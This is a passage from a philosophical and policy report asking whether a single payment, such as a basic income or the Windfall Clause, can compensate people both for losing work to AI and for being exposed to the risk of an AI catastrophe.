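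The result also depends heavily on what an immediate launch is compared with. Bostrom's simplest model compares it with never launching. His later models allow safety to improve while developers wait, and many of them favour a pause of some months or a few years once the system exists. Suppose a six-month pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. On the 1,400-year assumption, launching at once would still leave Ruth far better off than she would be without superintelligence. But it would give her over 50 fewer expected years of life than waiting would, even after allowing for the chance that she dies during the pause. She can therefore reasonably complain about the risk that the pause would have removed, even if she gains overall.

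A gain on average also doesn't mean that everyone gains. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose an 80-year-old woman has 8 years left, a 20-year-old woman has 60, and success would give each of them 20 more. By the reasoning of his first model, the older woman gains at any risk below 71%, but the younger one gains only below 25%. At a risk of 40%, the older woman would still gain, but the younger one would lose 12 years of life on average, which money could not easily make up for. This objection weakens as the risk falls, and at 5% both women would gain.

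More seriously, Ruth has not agreed to anything. Bostrom's heart patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who sedated her and operated without asking would have wronged her, even if the odds were good and she woke up cured. In their earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues call voluntary consent a hugely important principle and say that it often matters greatly whether people agree to something or have it imposed on them. Bostrom's 2026 paper also distinguishes what serves people's interests from what they say they want. People may doubt his estimates of the risk, or care more about their grandchildren than themselves. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, though their life expectancy would be the same.

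For example, Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Nobody could reasonably claim that he has agreed to the bargain just because a model predicts he would gain from it.

A defender of the single payment can reply that nobody could get consent from all eight billion people. If each person had a veto, nobody could build an airport or release a new vaccine. Such a rule would also allow a ban on superintelligence without anyone's consent, even though the ban might deprive a dying patient of her only chance of a cure. When we can't ask everyone, perhaps we should ask what people would have agreed to. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that most people would do well to agree now to a kind of insurance that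 redistributes some of the gains later, because nobody yet knows for certain who will build advanced AI, and an extra thousand dollars matters less to the rich than to the poor.

That reply works better for Ruth's displacement claim than for her risk claim. Most people would buy insurance against ending up poor in a rich world, and an AI dividend would pay out in exactly that case. But no dividend could pay out after a catastrophe, so we can't infer from an agreement to share the gains that people would also have agreed to the risk. Elected governments could vote on how much risk to allow, which would give developers some consent without requiring everyone's, although the girl in Azerbaijan would have no vote on a decision made in Washington.

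Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support particular policies. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would still quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defending the paper called its stance one possible component of a more plausible view. That seems the right weight to give it here. An expected gain is a good reason to think that Ruth's risk claim is smaller than it first appears, but it gives little reason to think she has waived it.

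### How the Windfall Clause would share profits

A plan to share AI's profits might change how carefully firms behave, and so change the risk of catastrophe, which this report has so far treated as fixed. If the plan made a catastrophe less likely, the same money could support displaced workers and reduce the risk for which they might otherwise claim compensation. The Windfall Clause is the best-developed plan of this kind.

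O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed it in a short paper, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set it out more fully in a report with the same title. An AI firm would sign a binding contract now, while nobody knows which firm, if any, will earn extraordinary profits. Each year it would compare its profits with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. It would then hand over a percentage of the profits in each bracket, much as people pay income tax:

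| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Independent distributors would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of humanity. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so the company would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. They offer the brackets only as an illustration.

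In their worked example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm gives nothing from its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it gives about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

A firm might sign because the promise costs little at the time. The short paper supposes that a firm has a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year. After discounting, the promise would cost the firm about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return, the firm might attract idealistic researchers and face less hostility from the public and from governments. The low expected cost is also the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law would allow directors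 to sign.

The short paper comes closer than the developers' own proposals to offering one payment for both harms. Its conclusion gives two reasons why it would be wrong for a few actors to keep the windfall: humanity would have borne the risk along the way, and mass unemployment might accompany the new wealth. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not develop the point about risk. Their four main reasons for the clause are employment, inequality, social stability, and better norms in the industry, and the clause has no formula tying the payment to the danger a firm has created.

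### Whether sharing profits would make a catastrophe less likely

The full report also discusses externalities, the harms or benefits that a firm's activity creates for other people. A firm that launches a dangerous system keeps the profits if all goes well, while outsiders bear most of the harm if it does not, so the firm has an incentive to take too much risk. Giving up part of the profits would weaken that incentive. A commenter in the EA Forum thread on the *FHI Report* was unconvinced, arguing that firms also benefit outsiders, and did not think the research the report cites on externalities supports its point. The commenter also warned that a firm could sign while the promise was cheap and have much less incentive to innovate once it became expensive.

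The clause is a crude way to charge for risk, because a firm that spent years making its system safe would pay at the same rate as a rival that had risked everyone's lives and been lucky. If the clause makes firms more careful, it must do so other than by charging riskier firms more, and a later model includes one such mechanism.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, with more safety slowing it down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Unlike society, firms care who wins. The strength of this preference is called *enmity*, e, and ranges from 0, where a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, to 1, where it regards a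 rival's victory as no better than disaster.

When firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ smaller than e, the leader chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e.

A leader with a small margin cuts back on safety because it fears being overtaken, and the more it hates losing, the more it cuts. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

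Suppose that the winner must now give away a share τ of its prize. Losing is less painful, because part of the money goes to causes that the loser values too. Bova and colleagues call the firms' dislike of these causes *donation enmity*, d, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

λ = (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, λ is 0.625. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, safety rises to 0.64, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 36%. If they pledge about 71%, the winner has enough reason to make its system completely safe. The winner is also better off than without the clause, because a smaller share of the prize with no risk of disaster is worth more to it than the whole prize with a 60% chance of disaster.

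Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain by joining, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. In a typical race between two firms with enmity of 0.5, both would do well to pledge everything as long as donation enmity was no higher than 0.4. With more competitors, or with firms closer together in capability, they would accept causes they liked even less. Learning who was ahead would rarely make a firm want to abandon the clause, though the leader might want to weaken it.

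These results are encouraging for the single payment, because the money that supports Ruth would also make her safer. But they depend on far larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind. Their $5 trillion firm gives away about a tenth of its profits. With the same margin, enmity and donation enmity as before, a 10% pledge would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 57%. The model also assumes that firms understand the danger. A developer that believed its system was already safe would see little reason to sign, and in the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause doesn't take effect for anyone until every competitor has joined.

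### The objection that the clause could worsen racing

A windfall clause might also make the race worse. Larks raised this possibility in "A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics", a March 2023 post listed on the EA Forum's *Windfall clause* page. The title suggests that the concern is the chief executive's control of the money. If a chief executive owned 2% of the firm in the worked example, her share of the $5 trillion profit would be $100 billion without the clause and about $90 billion with it. But if she could also choose where the donations go, she would control another $488 billion a year and might well race harder to get it.

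Bova and colleagues' equations lead to a similar result. Their clause makes firms safer because winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner could direct the money to its favourite causes, it might value the donations as highly as profit, while the losers resented them as much as they resented the winner's success. The gap between winning and losing would then be the same as without the clause, so the clause would not make firms safer. If the winner valued control over the donations more than profit, the gap would grow.

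Independent distributors are the obvious remedy, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the money protected from improper influence. But they also want developers to feel comfortable with the arrangement, since nobody can force a firm to sign. Letting firms help decide how the money is spent would make the clause less useful for safety, but fewer may sign if they have no say.

A tax would avoid part of this difficulty. In the model, firms become more careful because the winner gives up some of the prize, whether a contract or a law requires it. A government could tax every firm within its reach, including those that would never have signed a contract, and its legislature would decide how to spend the money. But most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. O'Keefe and colleagues regard payments across borders as a main advantage of their clause over most taxes. Without such payments, the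 girl in Azerbaijan would bear whatever risk remained and receive no compensation.

### A payment large enough for both

None of these arguments shows that a payment designed for job loss automatically covers the risk of catastrophe. A narrower claim is easier to defend: one scheme may serve both purposes if it reaches everyone exposed, begins before any catastrophe, and pays enough for both.

The illustrative Windfall Clause would usually not pay enough. If the distributors divided the $488 billion equally among today's eight billion people, each would get about $61 a year. Even if one firm's profits reached 10% of gross world product in 2060, each person's share would be only about $600. The share would reach roughly $7,300 if one firm's profits were half of gross world product, but few people would want a firm to have that much power. O'Keefe and colleagues did not promise equal payments,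 and the money would do more good if most of it went to the poorest people. But then many of the people exposed to the risk, probably including Ruth, would receive nothing for it.

The amount needed depends on the price put on the risk, but made-up figures can show how the scheme would work. Suppose fair compensation for the risk is $3,000 a year per person, and Ruth also needs $24,000 a year after losing her job. A universal payment of $24,000 would support her but leave nothing for the risk. A universal payment of $27,000 would cover both, but it would give her brother, who still has his job, $24,000 more than his exposure to the risk alone would justify. It would be cheaper to pay everyone $3,000 and add $24,000 for people who had lost their work. Ruth would still receive one cheque for $27,000 from a single fund, and her brother would receive $3,000.

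## The case that these are two separate debts

Suppose Ruth loses her payroll job and receives $27,000 a year, $24,000 for the lost job and $3,000 for the risk of catastrophe. Two years later, she finds another job at her old salary. The $24,000 should now stop, but the $3,000 should continue, because the AI systems that endanger her are still running and her new job doesn't protect her from them. If instead she were still out of work but developers had shut down every dangerous system, the $3,000 should stop and the $24,000 should continue. People who think there are two debts rely mainly on cases like these. They argue that if one claim can end while the other continues, paying one can't be the same as paying the other.

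Employers already pay separately for risk and for job loss. Suppose a roofing firm pays a worker an extra $2 an hour for working on steep roofs. At 500 hours a year, he collects $10,000 in hazard pay over ten years, and he never falls. Then the firm gives up roofing and owes him ten weeks' severance at $1,000 a week, which is another $10,000. The hazard pay doesn't reduce the severance he is owed, and the firm can't reclaim the hazard pay on the ground that he never fell, because he earned it by taking the risk.

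Paying twice is a concern when both payments are for the same danger. Robert Goodin's chapter *Compensation and Redistribution*, in Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), mentions a worker whose wages include a premium for the risk of an accident. If the accident happens, someone could argue that the worker has already been compensated and would be "double-dipping" if he claimed again. That argument might reduce what the brother could claim after a fall, but it doesn't affect his severance.

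The comparison with Ruth is imperfect because her brother agreed to the $2 and could have turned down the steep roofs, whereas Ruth has no contract with any AI developer about her job or her safety. Without an agreed price, it is harder to say how much a developer owes her for the risk. But it would be odd if not being asked gave her a weaker claim than his.

### Sharing things out and putting things right

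This argument rests on a distinction Aristotle draws in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, between justice in sharing out common possessions and justice in correcting a transaction that has gone wrong. Common possessions should be shared in proportion. If one partner put up three quarters of the money for a business and the other a quarter, they should split a $100 profit into $75 and $25. Correction uses only addition and subtraction. If the richer partner steals $10 from the poorer one, a judge takes $10 from him and gives it back. The judge would do the same if the poorer partner were the thief, regardless of which of them is the better man.

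Aristotle describes the judge as taking away the wrongdoer's gain, but he admits that the word "gain" fits some cases badly. A man who wounds another hasn't gained anything in the usual sense. The same problem would arise with a developer that endangered millions of people and made little money from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of Bill, who steals Alice's computer and damages it. He must buy her a new one, even if he ends up poorer than before the theft. On this view the victim's loss determines the size of the debt, so a developer could not reduce what it owed by pointing to its low profits.

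The encyclopedia also explains why Alice's claim is against Bill. Charles may have far more computers than he deserves, and taking one of his might make the overall distribution fairer, but it is Bill who must compensate her for the theft. If Alice had lost her computer in a boating accident, an insurance scheme might owe her a replacement as a matter of distributive justice, but she would have no claim in corrective justice.

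Jules Coleman, in *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995), explains the difference by asking who has a reason to act. When a hurricane wrecks a town, everyone in the same political community has a reason to help, although nobody caused the storm. When Coleman promises to meet someone for lunch and doesn't turn up, he has a reason to apologise that nobody else has. Corrective justice creates reasons of this second kind. Coleman thinks every plausible account of it has three elements: a human being caused the loss, the remedy is repair, and some relationship between the two parties makes the claim apply to this person rather than to people in general. In his own account, the loss must also be wrongful.

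Coleman had earlier held the "annulment thesis", which says that justice requires only that wrongful gains and losses be cancelled, no matter who cancels them. According to Papayannis (2012), he gave this up after an objection from the philosopher Stephen Perry, and later had serious doubts about its replacement too. If the annulment thesis were right, a public fund could in principle settle a debt that an AI developer had incurred. On the view that replaced it, someone else's money might fully compensate the victim, but the developer would still have failed to do its duty.

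### How the two claims differ

Aristotle, Coleman and Goodin do not discuss payments for AI in these works, so what follows applies their general theory to a new case.

Ruth's claim over losing her job looks more like the hurricane victims' claim than the theft victim's. Her employer lawfully replaced her with software, and the developer sold the employer a useful product. Customers who wanted cheaper payroll services contributed too. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for bad outcomes that many people produce together while mostly following accepted rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports the objection that complaining of injustice makes no sense unless someone is to blame. Even if that objection is right, Ruth could still have a claim on her fellow citizens, because the hurricane victims have one even though nobody wronged them. She would have an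 additional, corrective claim if her employer had promised her a year's notice and broken the promise.

The risk claim is more like Bill's debt to Alice, since particular companies build and run the dangerous systems. But a developer could deny that Ruth has suffered a wrongful loss. It could argue that exposure that never leads to harm isn't a loss, an objection the next section discusses, or that the expected benefits are large enough to justify its work.

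Someone may owe compensation even for a justified act. Loren Lomasky, another contributor to Chapman's collection, discusses a backpacker who saves his own life by breaking into a stranger's cabin and using what he finds there. The backpacker was right to do it, but Lomasky thinks he still has to compensate the owner. Gerald Gaus, in the same book, argues that money can repair harm but not the wrong of showing someone disrespect. If Gaus is correct and imposing risk on people is disrespectful, no dividend, however large, would completely settle the risk claim.

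Even Bostrom and colleagues, whose Risk Compensation Principle is the main inspiration for a single payment, discuss the two harms separately. They cover exposure to catastrophic AI risk under "risk externalities" and lost wages under "reshuffling", where they recommend continuity to anyone who dislikes large shifts in wealth and power. A government could achieve perfect continuity, with everyone keeping the same income and rank, without reducing the catastrophic risk.

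| | Displacement claim | Risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| What creates it | AI takes a person's work or lowers her pay | A developer exposes her to a chance of catastrophe without her consent |
| Who holds it | Workers who lose jobs or pay | Everyone exposed, in any country, with or without a job |
| Who owes it | Mainly the political community, through taxes; sometimes the employer | The developers who create the risk, and perhaps governments that permit it |
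| How to measure it | By the pay she lost or the income she needs | By the probability and severity of the harm |
| When it falls due | When she loses the job or the pay | While the exposure lasts, before any catastrophe |
| What would end it | New work at similar pay, or enough income without it | An end to the exposure, and payment for the exposure she has already borne |

The entries on who owes the money are the most disputable. Some people would also hold developers responsible for lost jobs, particularly if a company set out to automate a whole occupation. Both claims would then have the same debtor, but a person can owe two debts to the same creditor. If Ruth's brother borrowed $500 from her and also dented her car, repaying the loan wouldn't cover the damage to the car.

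### Goodin's doubts about the boundary

Goodin gives reasons to think that compensation and redistribution are more closely related than this suggests. The two seem to conflict, because compensation returns people to the position they were in before and redistribution moves them to a different one, so a government that does both seems to undo its own work. He thinks the conflict disappears once we see why compensation matters.

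The reason for compensation can't be that the old distribution was fair, because courts don't check whether it was. Anyone who sprays graffiti on Standard Oil's petrol pumps has to pay for the cleaning, even if John D. Rockefeller built the company by dubious means. Compensation can't always be a response to wrongdoing either, because workers' compensation and New Zealand's general accident scheme both pay for injuries without anybody having to prove fault.

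Goodin's own explanation is that people reasonably plan their lives on the assumption that things will stay much as they are. It is good for them to be able to carry out those plans, and prompt, certain and complete compensation lets them do so. Redistribution is compatible with this if it follows rules people know in advance. A progressive income tax that was law before Ruth started work doesn't wreck her plans, because she could allow for it when she made them. Goodin suggests more tentatively that the same concern can require redistribution, because people who don't know where they will sleep tonight find it very hard to think about next year.

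This does blur the boundary for Ruth's displacement claim. Wage insurance would protect the plans she made on her old salary, such as paying off a house, and a basic income would let her make new ones. Both serve the same purpose, and neither requires anyone to have wronged her, so it may not matter much whether we call the money compensation or redistribution.

If no AI catastrophe comes, Ruth may pay off her house, retire and never change her plans because of the risk. Under Goodin's theory alone, she might then be owed very little for her exposure to it, unless fear of a catastrophe had led her to stop saving or decide against having children. She could reply that an expectation can be reasonable on moral grounds as well as statistical ones. Goodin himself says that people may reasonably expect not to become victims of crime, even where crime is common, and she may likewise expect strangers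 not to gamble with her life. But if the gamble didn't disturb her plans, it is unclear what compensation would restore. Someone who accepted all of Goodin's theory might therefore decide that her risk claim is weak, but that would not mean her basic income had paid it.

In a reply to Goodin, Elizabeth Anderson argues that he tries to explain too much with a single idea, protecting what people rely on. Workers at struggling firms had no good reason to expect their jobs to last, so unemployment insurance must serve other purposes too. It also meets basic needs and makes it possible to plan at all. Anderson accepts that compensation and redistribution often share such aims, but she wants separate rules for them because rules express reasons as well as produce results. If courts excused poor people from paying for damage they did to the rich, the courts would be telling everyone that the rich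 don't deserve equal moral consideration. She would reduce income inequality through measures such as a progressive income tax instead.

Saul Levmore, also replying to Goodin, puts more weight on deterrence. After a negligent oil spill off California, fishermen won damages for their lost profits. Yet if a careless driver injures one fisherman, the partner who can't take the boat out alone gets nothing, although his loss is just as real. Levmore argues that the injured man will sue the driver anyway, whereas nobody else was in an obvious position to sue over the spill. Without the fishermen's claims, the oil company would have had little reason to take more care next time.

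Since a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue, any charge meant to make developers careful would have to be imposed beforehand. A basic income funded by general taxation would give them no reason to be careful, because it would cost a developer the same whether or not its systems were safe.

### Four ways things could turn out

The table shows how three of the schemes described earlier would work in four hypothetical cases: OpenAI's automatic safety net, its public wealth fund, and a profit-based pledge such as the Windfall Clause. The cases differ in whether AI destroys many jobs and whether it causes a catastrophe. In every case, all three schemes exist and developers have imposed a real risk.

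| Outcome | Automatic safety net | Public wealth fund | Profit-based pledge | Claims that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss, no catastrophe | Pays people who lose work | Pays if its investments do well | Pays if a firm's profits are extraordinary | Displacement claims for many; risk claims for everyone exposed |
| Mass job loss, then catastrophe | Pays until the catastrophe, and afterwards only if the government still functions | May pay beforehand; probably little or nothing afterwards | May pay beforehand; probably nothing afterwards | Both, plus claims for the harm itself |
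| Few jobs lost, then catastrophe | Pays nothing extra beforehand | May pay beforehand; probably little or nothing afterwards | May pay beforehand; probably nothing afterwards | A few displacement claims; risk claims for everyone exposed, plus claims for the harm itself |
| Few jobs lost, no catastrophe | Pays nothing extra | Pays if its investments do well | Pays if a firm's profits are extraordinary | A few displacement claims; risk claims for everyone exposed |

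The single payment works best when AI destroys many jobs and no catastrophe follows. Most of the people in distress then receive some money, and few are likely to ask whether it was for losing their jobs or for being put in danger. Even then, Ruth's brother would get nothing from the safety net if he kept his job, though he was in as much danger as she was.

An AI catastrophe that didn't kill everyone could accidentally trigger payments meant for job loss. If an AI system helped to start an epidemic that killed a tenth of the population, shops and offices would close, unemployment would soar, and a government that still worked would send out extra money. Because the threshold depends on employment, that money would go to people who had lost their jobs, and a woman who had lost her husband but kept her job would get none of it.

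The most awkward outcome for the single payment is also the happiest one. Suppose that for ten years developers impose a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would kill everybody. The chance of its happening at some point in the decade is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

For eight billion people, that is an expected toll of about 80 million lives. The ten years pass without a catastrophe. AI turns out to be a helpful tool that replaces few workers, Ruth keeps her job, and competition keeps the developers' profits modest.

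The safety net never reaches its threshold, so it pays nothing extra. The pledge pays nothing either, because the illustrative Windfall Clause starts at 0.1% of world output. In a $100 trillion world economy, a developer could make $100 billion a year and owe nothing. The wealth fund would pay Americans, but not the girl in Azerbaijan. If it held $340 billion and distributed 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would get $40 annually, and Ruth would have $400 at the end of the decade.

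The $400 is a small sum, but the main trouble is that it depended on the fund's return and not on the danger Ruth was in. With the same return, she would have received $400 if the risk had been ten times as high or if the systems had been perfectly safe. Much higher profits might have brought her $40,000, perhaps more than enough to compensate for the danger, but that amount wouldn't have depended on the danger either.

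The roofing firm would still owe hazard pay after a year without falls, and by the same reasoning a developer would still owe compensation for the risk after a decade that went well. If the encyclopedia is right about Bill and the damaged computer, modest profits would not be much of an excuse either. They might leave the developer unable to pay, which is a reason to collect the money earlier or require insurance.

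### Better triggers, pooled budgets and labels

Defenders of the single payment can say that the fourth outcome is a problem of design. Nothing stops a government from starting payments when a developer first runs a sufficiently dangerous system, and raising them when auditors find that the danger has grown. OpenAI's list already includes audits of highly capable models and reports of near misses, which could supply some of the information. Ruth's annual payment would then be

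P = D + R,

where D depends on the pay she has lost and R on the danger she faces.

This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, because a scheme built this way would have paid Ruth in the quiet decade. She would get one cheque, but the government would keep separate accounts for D and R, because it would have to calculate them from different facts, start and stop them on different dates, and send R to people in other countries who had no claim to D.

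Levmore offers a better reason for putting the money together. His example is smog in Los Angeles, where perhaps five million drivers affect twelve million people. Lawsuits between all of them would be unmanageable, and would move so much money that the courts would in effect be deciding how to distribute wealth. If compensation has to happen on that scale, he suggests, a government may as well use its ordinary tools for mass redistribution. The risk from AI falls on eight billion people, so his point is even stronger there. But a government can pay many claims out of one budget and still charge each person who caused the harm, and Levmore himself would keep fines and licences for the polluters.

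Ronald Dworkin's approach, as Coleman describes it, might permit more thorough pooling. It involves separating losses that people cause from other misfortunes, then deciding how to share them fairly. A government could count lost jobs and exposure to catastrophe together and divide the total burden fairly. Coleman objects that this isn't corrective justice, because it leaves out repair and the relationship between the person who caused a loss and the person who suffered it.

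Pooling money among citizens can't compensate them for catastrophic risk the way it can for lost jobs. Suppose ten out of 100 adults lose their jobs and need $24,000 each. A tax of $2,400 on everyone would raise the money. Each of the ten would be $21,600 better off, and the other 90 would have paid a modest premium to insure against the same loss. Now suppose all 100 are in equal danger and the government owes each of them $3,000 for it. If it raises the money by taxing each of them $3,000, nobody gains anything. A progressive tax would leave poorer people with a gain, but at the expense of richer people who were just as exposed.

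Insurance works for job loss because some people lose more than others. Everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, so compensation for it has to come from whoever creates the risk or profits from it. Taxpayers could therefore cover every displacement claim without any money from the developers, but they could not compensate themselves for the risk. Of the differences in the table, this one seems the hardest for a defender of the single payment to answer. A fund holding shares donated by the developers would at least partly avoid the problem, because the money would come from the developers' owners.

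Ruth herself may not care about any of this. She can pay her rent from either account, and if the payments were generous, permanent and open to everyone, a label would make little difference to how she lived. Anderson thinks people care about the reason for a payment as well as the amount, and some surely do. But it would be presumptuous to tell Ruth that she should prefer $20,000 with the right explanation to $27,000 without one.

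The label matters when somebody wants to stop paying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, "we demand justice, but we beg for charity". A developer can stop making gifts after a bad year, but it would still owe a debt. Legislators might also reasonably decide that a scheme to help people through mass unemployment had served its purpose once nearly everyone was back at work. If they had never separated the $3,000 from the $24,000, they would probably cancel both. Ruth's brother would then lose $3,000 a year because other people had found jobs, although he had never been out of work and was in as much danger as before.

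## Views that reject the idea of repayment

Suppose Ruth billed an AI developer $24,000 for her lost job and $3,000 for the risk of catastrophe. The developer might refuse to pay either amount. It could argue that nobody wrongs a worker by offering her employer a cheaper alternative, and that it owes nothing for a risk that has caused no harm. Some of Ruth's supporters might tell her to withdraw the bill because they don't think a company should be able to buy the right to endanger her life.

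### Losing to a competitor

The classic defence of the developer's position on jobs is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society may interfere with people's actions only if they damage, or will probably damage, other people's interests, but that such damage doesn't always justify interference. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. Mill thought humanity was better off if this didn't deter people from pursuing their aims, so he concluded that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared. He made an exception where people win by force, fraud or treachery.

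If another clerk offered to do Ruth's job for $30,000, hardly anyone would say that he owed her the difference. A developer can say that it has done the same thing with software. Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, broadly supports this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, it protects people's property, but not their interest in having adequate resources or favourable conditions for what they want to do. Ruth could therefore sue a competitor for carelessly damaging her computer, but not for the salary she lost because the competitor was skilful.

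The exception for fraud might help some workers. Alex Bores, whose proposal for an "AI Dividend" Semafor describes, argues that AI companies are getting rich from "our data, our ideas, our work". If a developer had tricked Ruth's firm into handing over her records and used them to train its payroll software, Mill could accept that she had a complaint. But her complaint would be about the records rather than the loss of her job, since a clerk whose records were taken in the same way would have the same complaint even if he kept his job.

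Mill's defence of competition also depends on competition making people in general better off. He did not think that free trade was part of sellers' personal liberty. He thought society may regulate trade in principle because it affects other people, and he objected to restrictions only because they don't produce the results people want from them. A clerk who loses a job to another clerk can usually compete for a different one, and as a customer she gains from thousands of contests that she isn't in. If AI beat nearly everyone at nearly everything, most people might end up worse off. They would then have a good reason to ask whether the rule still served the general interest.

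### Losses that work through prices

Economists distinguish two ways of making somebody worse off. A factory that dumps waste in a river may kill fish that a fisherman would have caught, while a new boat that brings more fish to market lowers the price he gets for his own. He could lose the same amount either way. But when the price falls, his customers save what he loses on each fish, whereas nobody gets the fish that the waste killed. Economists call the loss from the lower price a *pecuniary externality*, and most see no general reason to make the new boat's owner pay for it.

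Ruth's lost salary resembles the lower price of fish. Suppose her employer replaces her with software that costs $10,000 a year, and she finds another job at $35,000. She loses $13,000, but her employer saves $38,000, so together they are $25,000 better off. A factory owner who saved $38,000 by killing $60,000 worth of a fisherman's fish would leave the two of them $22,000 worse off in total, and he would probably do it anyway unless he had to pay for the fish.

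This works less well in real labour markets. If the software cost $40,000, the employer would still save $8,000 by replacing Ruth, but she would lose $13,000, leaving them $5,000 worse off between them. In a textbook market, Ruth would offer to stay for $39,000, and both would be better off than if she were replaced. In practice, few employers discuss a pay cut with the worker before they buy software. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz also showed in 1986 that losses through prices can make an economy less efficient when people lack information or can't buy insurance. Ruth, for example, would struggle to buy insurance against the disappearance of payroll work.

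A catastrophe would be like the poisoned river. It would kill people directly, and their losses would not be savings for anyone else. Mill counted the "probability of damage" among the things that can justify interference. So someone who dismisses Ruth's displacement claim on these grounds has no reason yet to dismiss her risk claim.

### Helping the people who lose

Ruth has a case for being helped even if nobody wronged her. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change makes society better off if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. The $10,000 software passes this test, because Ruth's employer could give her $13,000 and keep $25,000. But the test doesn't require the employer to give her anything. If we tell Ruth to accept her loss because society as a whole gains, she can fairly ask why she should pay for that gain when the argument itself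 implies that there is enough money to compensate her.

In 1962 Congress applied this reasoning to international trade when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to Americans who lost their jobs because of imports. Workers could qualify without showing that a foreign competitor had wronged them.

A programme like this would give more help to a clerk who loses her job to AI than to one whose firm went bankrupt for some other reason, though both have the same rent to pay. That is a good argument for helping both, through something like a basic income or a negative income tax. Helping both would also make the payment look even less like compensation from a developer.

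Politicians and economists mostly argue about basic income in this way. Bores calls his dividend an "insurance policy". He would fund it with a tax on AI use and government stakes in the leading AI firms, and it would begin automatically when the economy met certain conditions. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost half of today's federal budget, and that it made little sense to debate a new entitlement for a collapse in employment nobody had seen yet. Cost and likelihood are the right things to discuss when choosing a policy, but they would matter much less if the payments were a debt, because a debtor who can't afford to pay still owes the money.

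If a basic income is a policy choice rather than repayment for lost jobs, the objection that one payment confuses two debts no longer works as stated, because at most one debt remains, the one for imposing risk. But the absence of a debt for job loss wouldn't entitle a developer to count the income as compensation for risk. If taxpayers fund a basic income to help people through mass unemployment, the developer hasn't paid Ruth anything for endangering her.

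### What a risk takes from someone who escapes it

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) asks whether a danger that never results in injury is itself a harm. In its example, a woman plays a round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never plays again. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened or move house, and those effects would harm her. If she never finds out, everyone agrees that the woman did something terrible, but it is much harder to say what the housemate lost.

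If no AI catastrophe happens, the girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI will be in the housemate's position. Whether she has been harmed matters because, as Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, many people think a wrongdoer owes compensation only to someone he has harmed.

Stephen Perry thinks that exposing someone to a risk does not in itself harm them. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003), he argues that people have certain core interests, such as staying alive, keeping their health and avoiding pain, and that harming someone means setting back one of these. On his view, Ruth also has an interest in nobody putting her life at risk, but only because she has an interest in staying alive. If the danger passes and she never feels afraid, none of her core interests has been set back. Perry calls this part of his argument tentative, and it rests partly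 on what he describes as a strong intuition. Zhou argues against the view in *Undesirably risky affairs* but says it is the dominant one.

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure to risk frustrates a preference. Other things being equal, people want a chance of something good and don't want a chance of something bad. A lottery ticket makes its owner a little better off before the draw, and on Finkelstein's view an unwanted risk likewise makes Ruth a little worse off, even if the harm never happens.

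Bowen doubts that this kind of preference counts. He describes a man called Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes, so getting what he wanted did him no good. Similarly, the housemate wants to avoid danger because she doesn't want to be shot. She wasn't shot, so it isn't clear that she is worse off. Bowen admits that somebody might want to avoid risk for its own sake, and that exposure to risk could then harm them. But it would be strange if playing Russian roulette with a sleeping woman were serious only when she had this unusual preference.

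John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks exposure to risk takes away safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker can no longer use the path safely, even if she never goes that way or hears about the trap. She has fewer acceptable ways to live, and so less autonomy. Bowen replies that babies and people with advanced dementia have no autonomy of this kind to lose, yet it would be just as wrong to play Russian roulette with them.

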